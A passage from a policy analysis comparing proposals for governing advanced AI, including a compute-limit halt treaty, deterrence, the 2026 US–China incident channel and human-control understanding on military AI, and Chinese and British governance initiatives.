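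The halt would require large sacrifices. Its 10²⁴ limit is below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, and 50 to 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, and the draft makes exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars and medicine. But Scher and colleagues admit that the world would give up benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough to sign. In an appendix, they suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, then adding limits as political support grows.

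The draft still allows force. If sanctions failed to stop a country from pursuing superintelligence, members could take steps to disrupt its work. A state that broke the rules would face much the same threat as under MAIM, but it would know which rules it had broken, and inspectors might have evidence to show the world.

The two routes could end in a similar place. Scher and colleagues include a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the halt, along with years of success in alignment research. Such a project is close to a supervised recursion, but they want much of the safety research finished first.

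A US crash program would make this route harder even if it failed to build AGI. Scher and colleagues think large secret government datacenters probably did not exist in 2025, which makes it easier to account for the world's chips. A crash program might build some, and China might respond by building its own. If the program succeeded, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as what they trained, because a model able to automate AI research could keep improving algorithms without new chips.

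### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese leaders took some small steps in 2026. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but neither government had made clear which incidents would justify a call or what each would have to disclose.

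China confirmed both measures. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by China's state news agency Xinhua, still uses the term "artificial intelligence". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

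The channel most resembles the early confidence-building stage of MIRI's route. It could also help with MAIM's escalation ladder. If a fault shut down a Chinese datacenter, for example, Beijing could ask whether Washington was responsible before it retaliated. The two governments could use the dialogue to discuss red lines, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. But neither the channel nor the dialogue provides verification, since each government still decides what to tell the other.

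The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

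Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024, three days before the US–China Commission published its report, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but it is unclear whether "involved" means approving each strike or supervising a system that chooses its own targets. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that human approval can turn into a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". They think this approval matters most for severe or escalatory attacks.

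This understanding does not match any step on MAIM's exit path. A government could obey it and still build superintelligence, as long as an officer approved the attacks the system planned. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because satellite images cannot show who approved a strike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that checking AI weapons would require a computing system every country trusted, and calls this an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge.

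### Chinese and British proposals

The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026) that at the September summit Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. They disagreed again in November, when Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

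China had been making proposals of this kind for several years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. These proposals come closest to benefit-sharing because they offer wide membership and help for poorer countries. But China does not set the usual condition that countries give up advanced AI in return. The proposals also conflict directly with the chip controls that Amodei and O'Keefe rely on.

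Xi's calls for safety are weak evidence that China would accept a halt, though they might be sincere. A country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader, and endorsing "human control" commits China to little while the term is undefined. Washington could learn more by proposing a specific exchange, such as letting each country's inspectors visit one large datacenter in the other. China's response would show whether it is willing to accept the intrusion that any serious agreement would require.

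Britain proposed something closer to shared standards. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

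The disclosure rules could extend the US–China incident channel to other countries. The independent checks resemble the inspections in O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, and they could be a first step toward verification if they let foreign experts examine American and Chinese laboratories. If each country checked only its own companies, rivals would learn little they could trust. The G20 is a suitable place for Britain to negotiate because it includes both the United States and China, but Britain would need the agreement of a US president who had rejected global regulation less than two weeks earlier.
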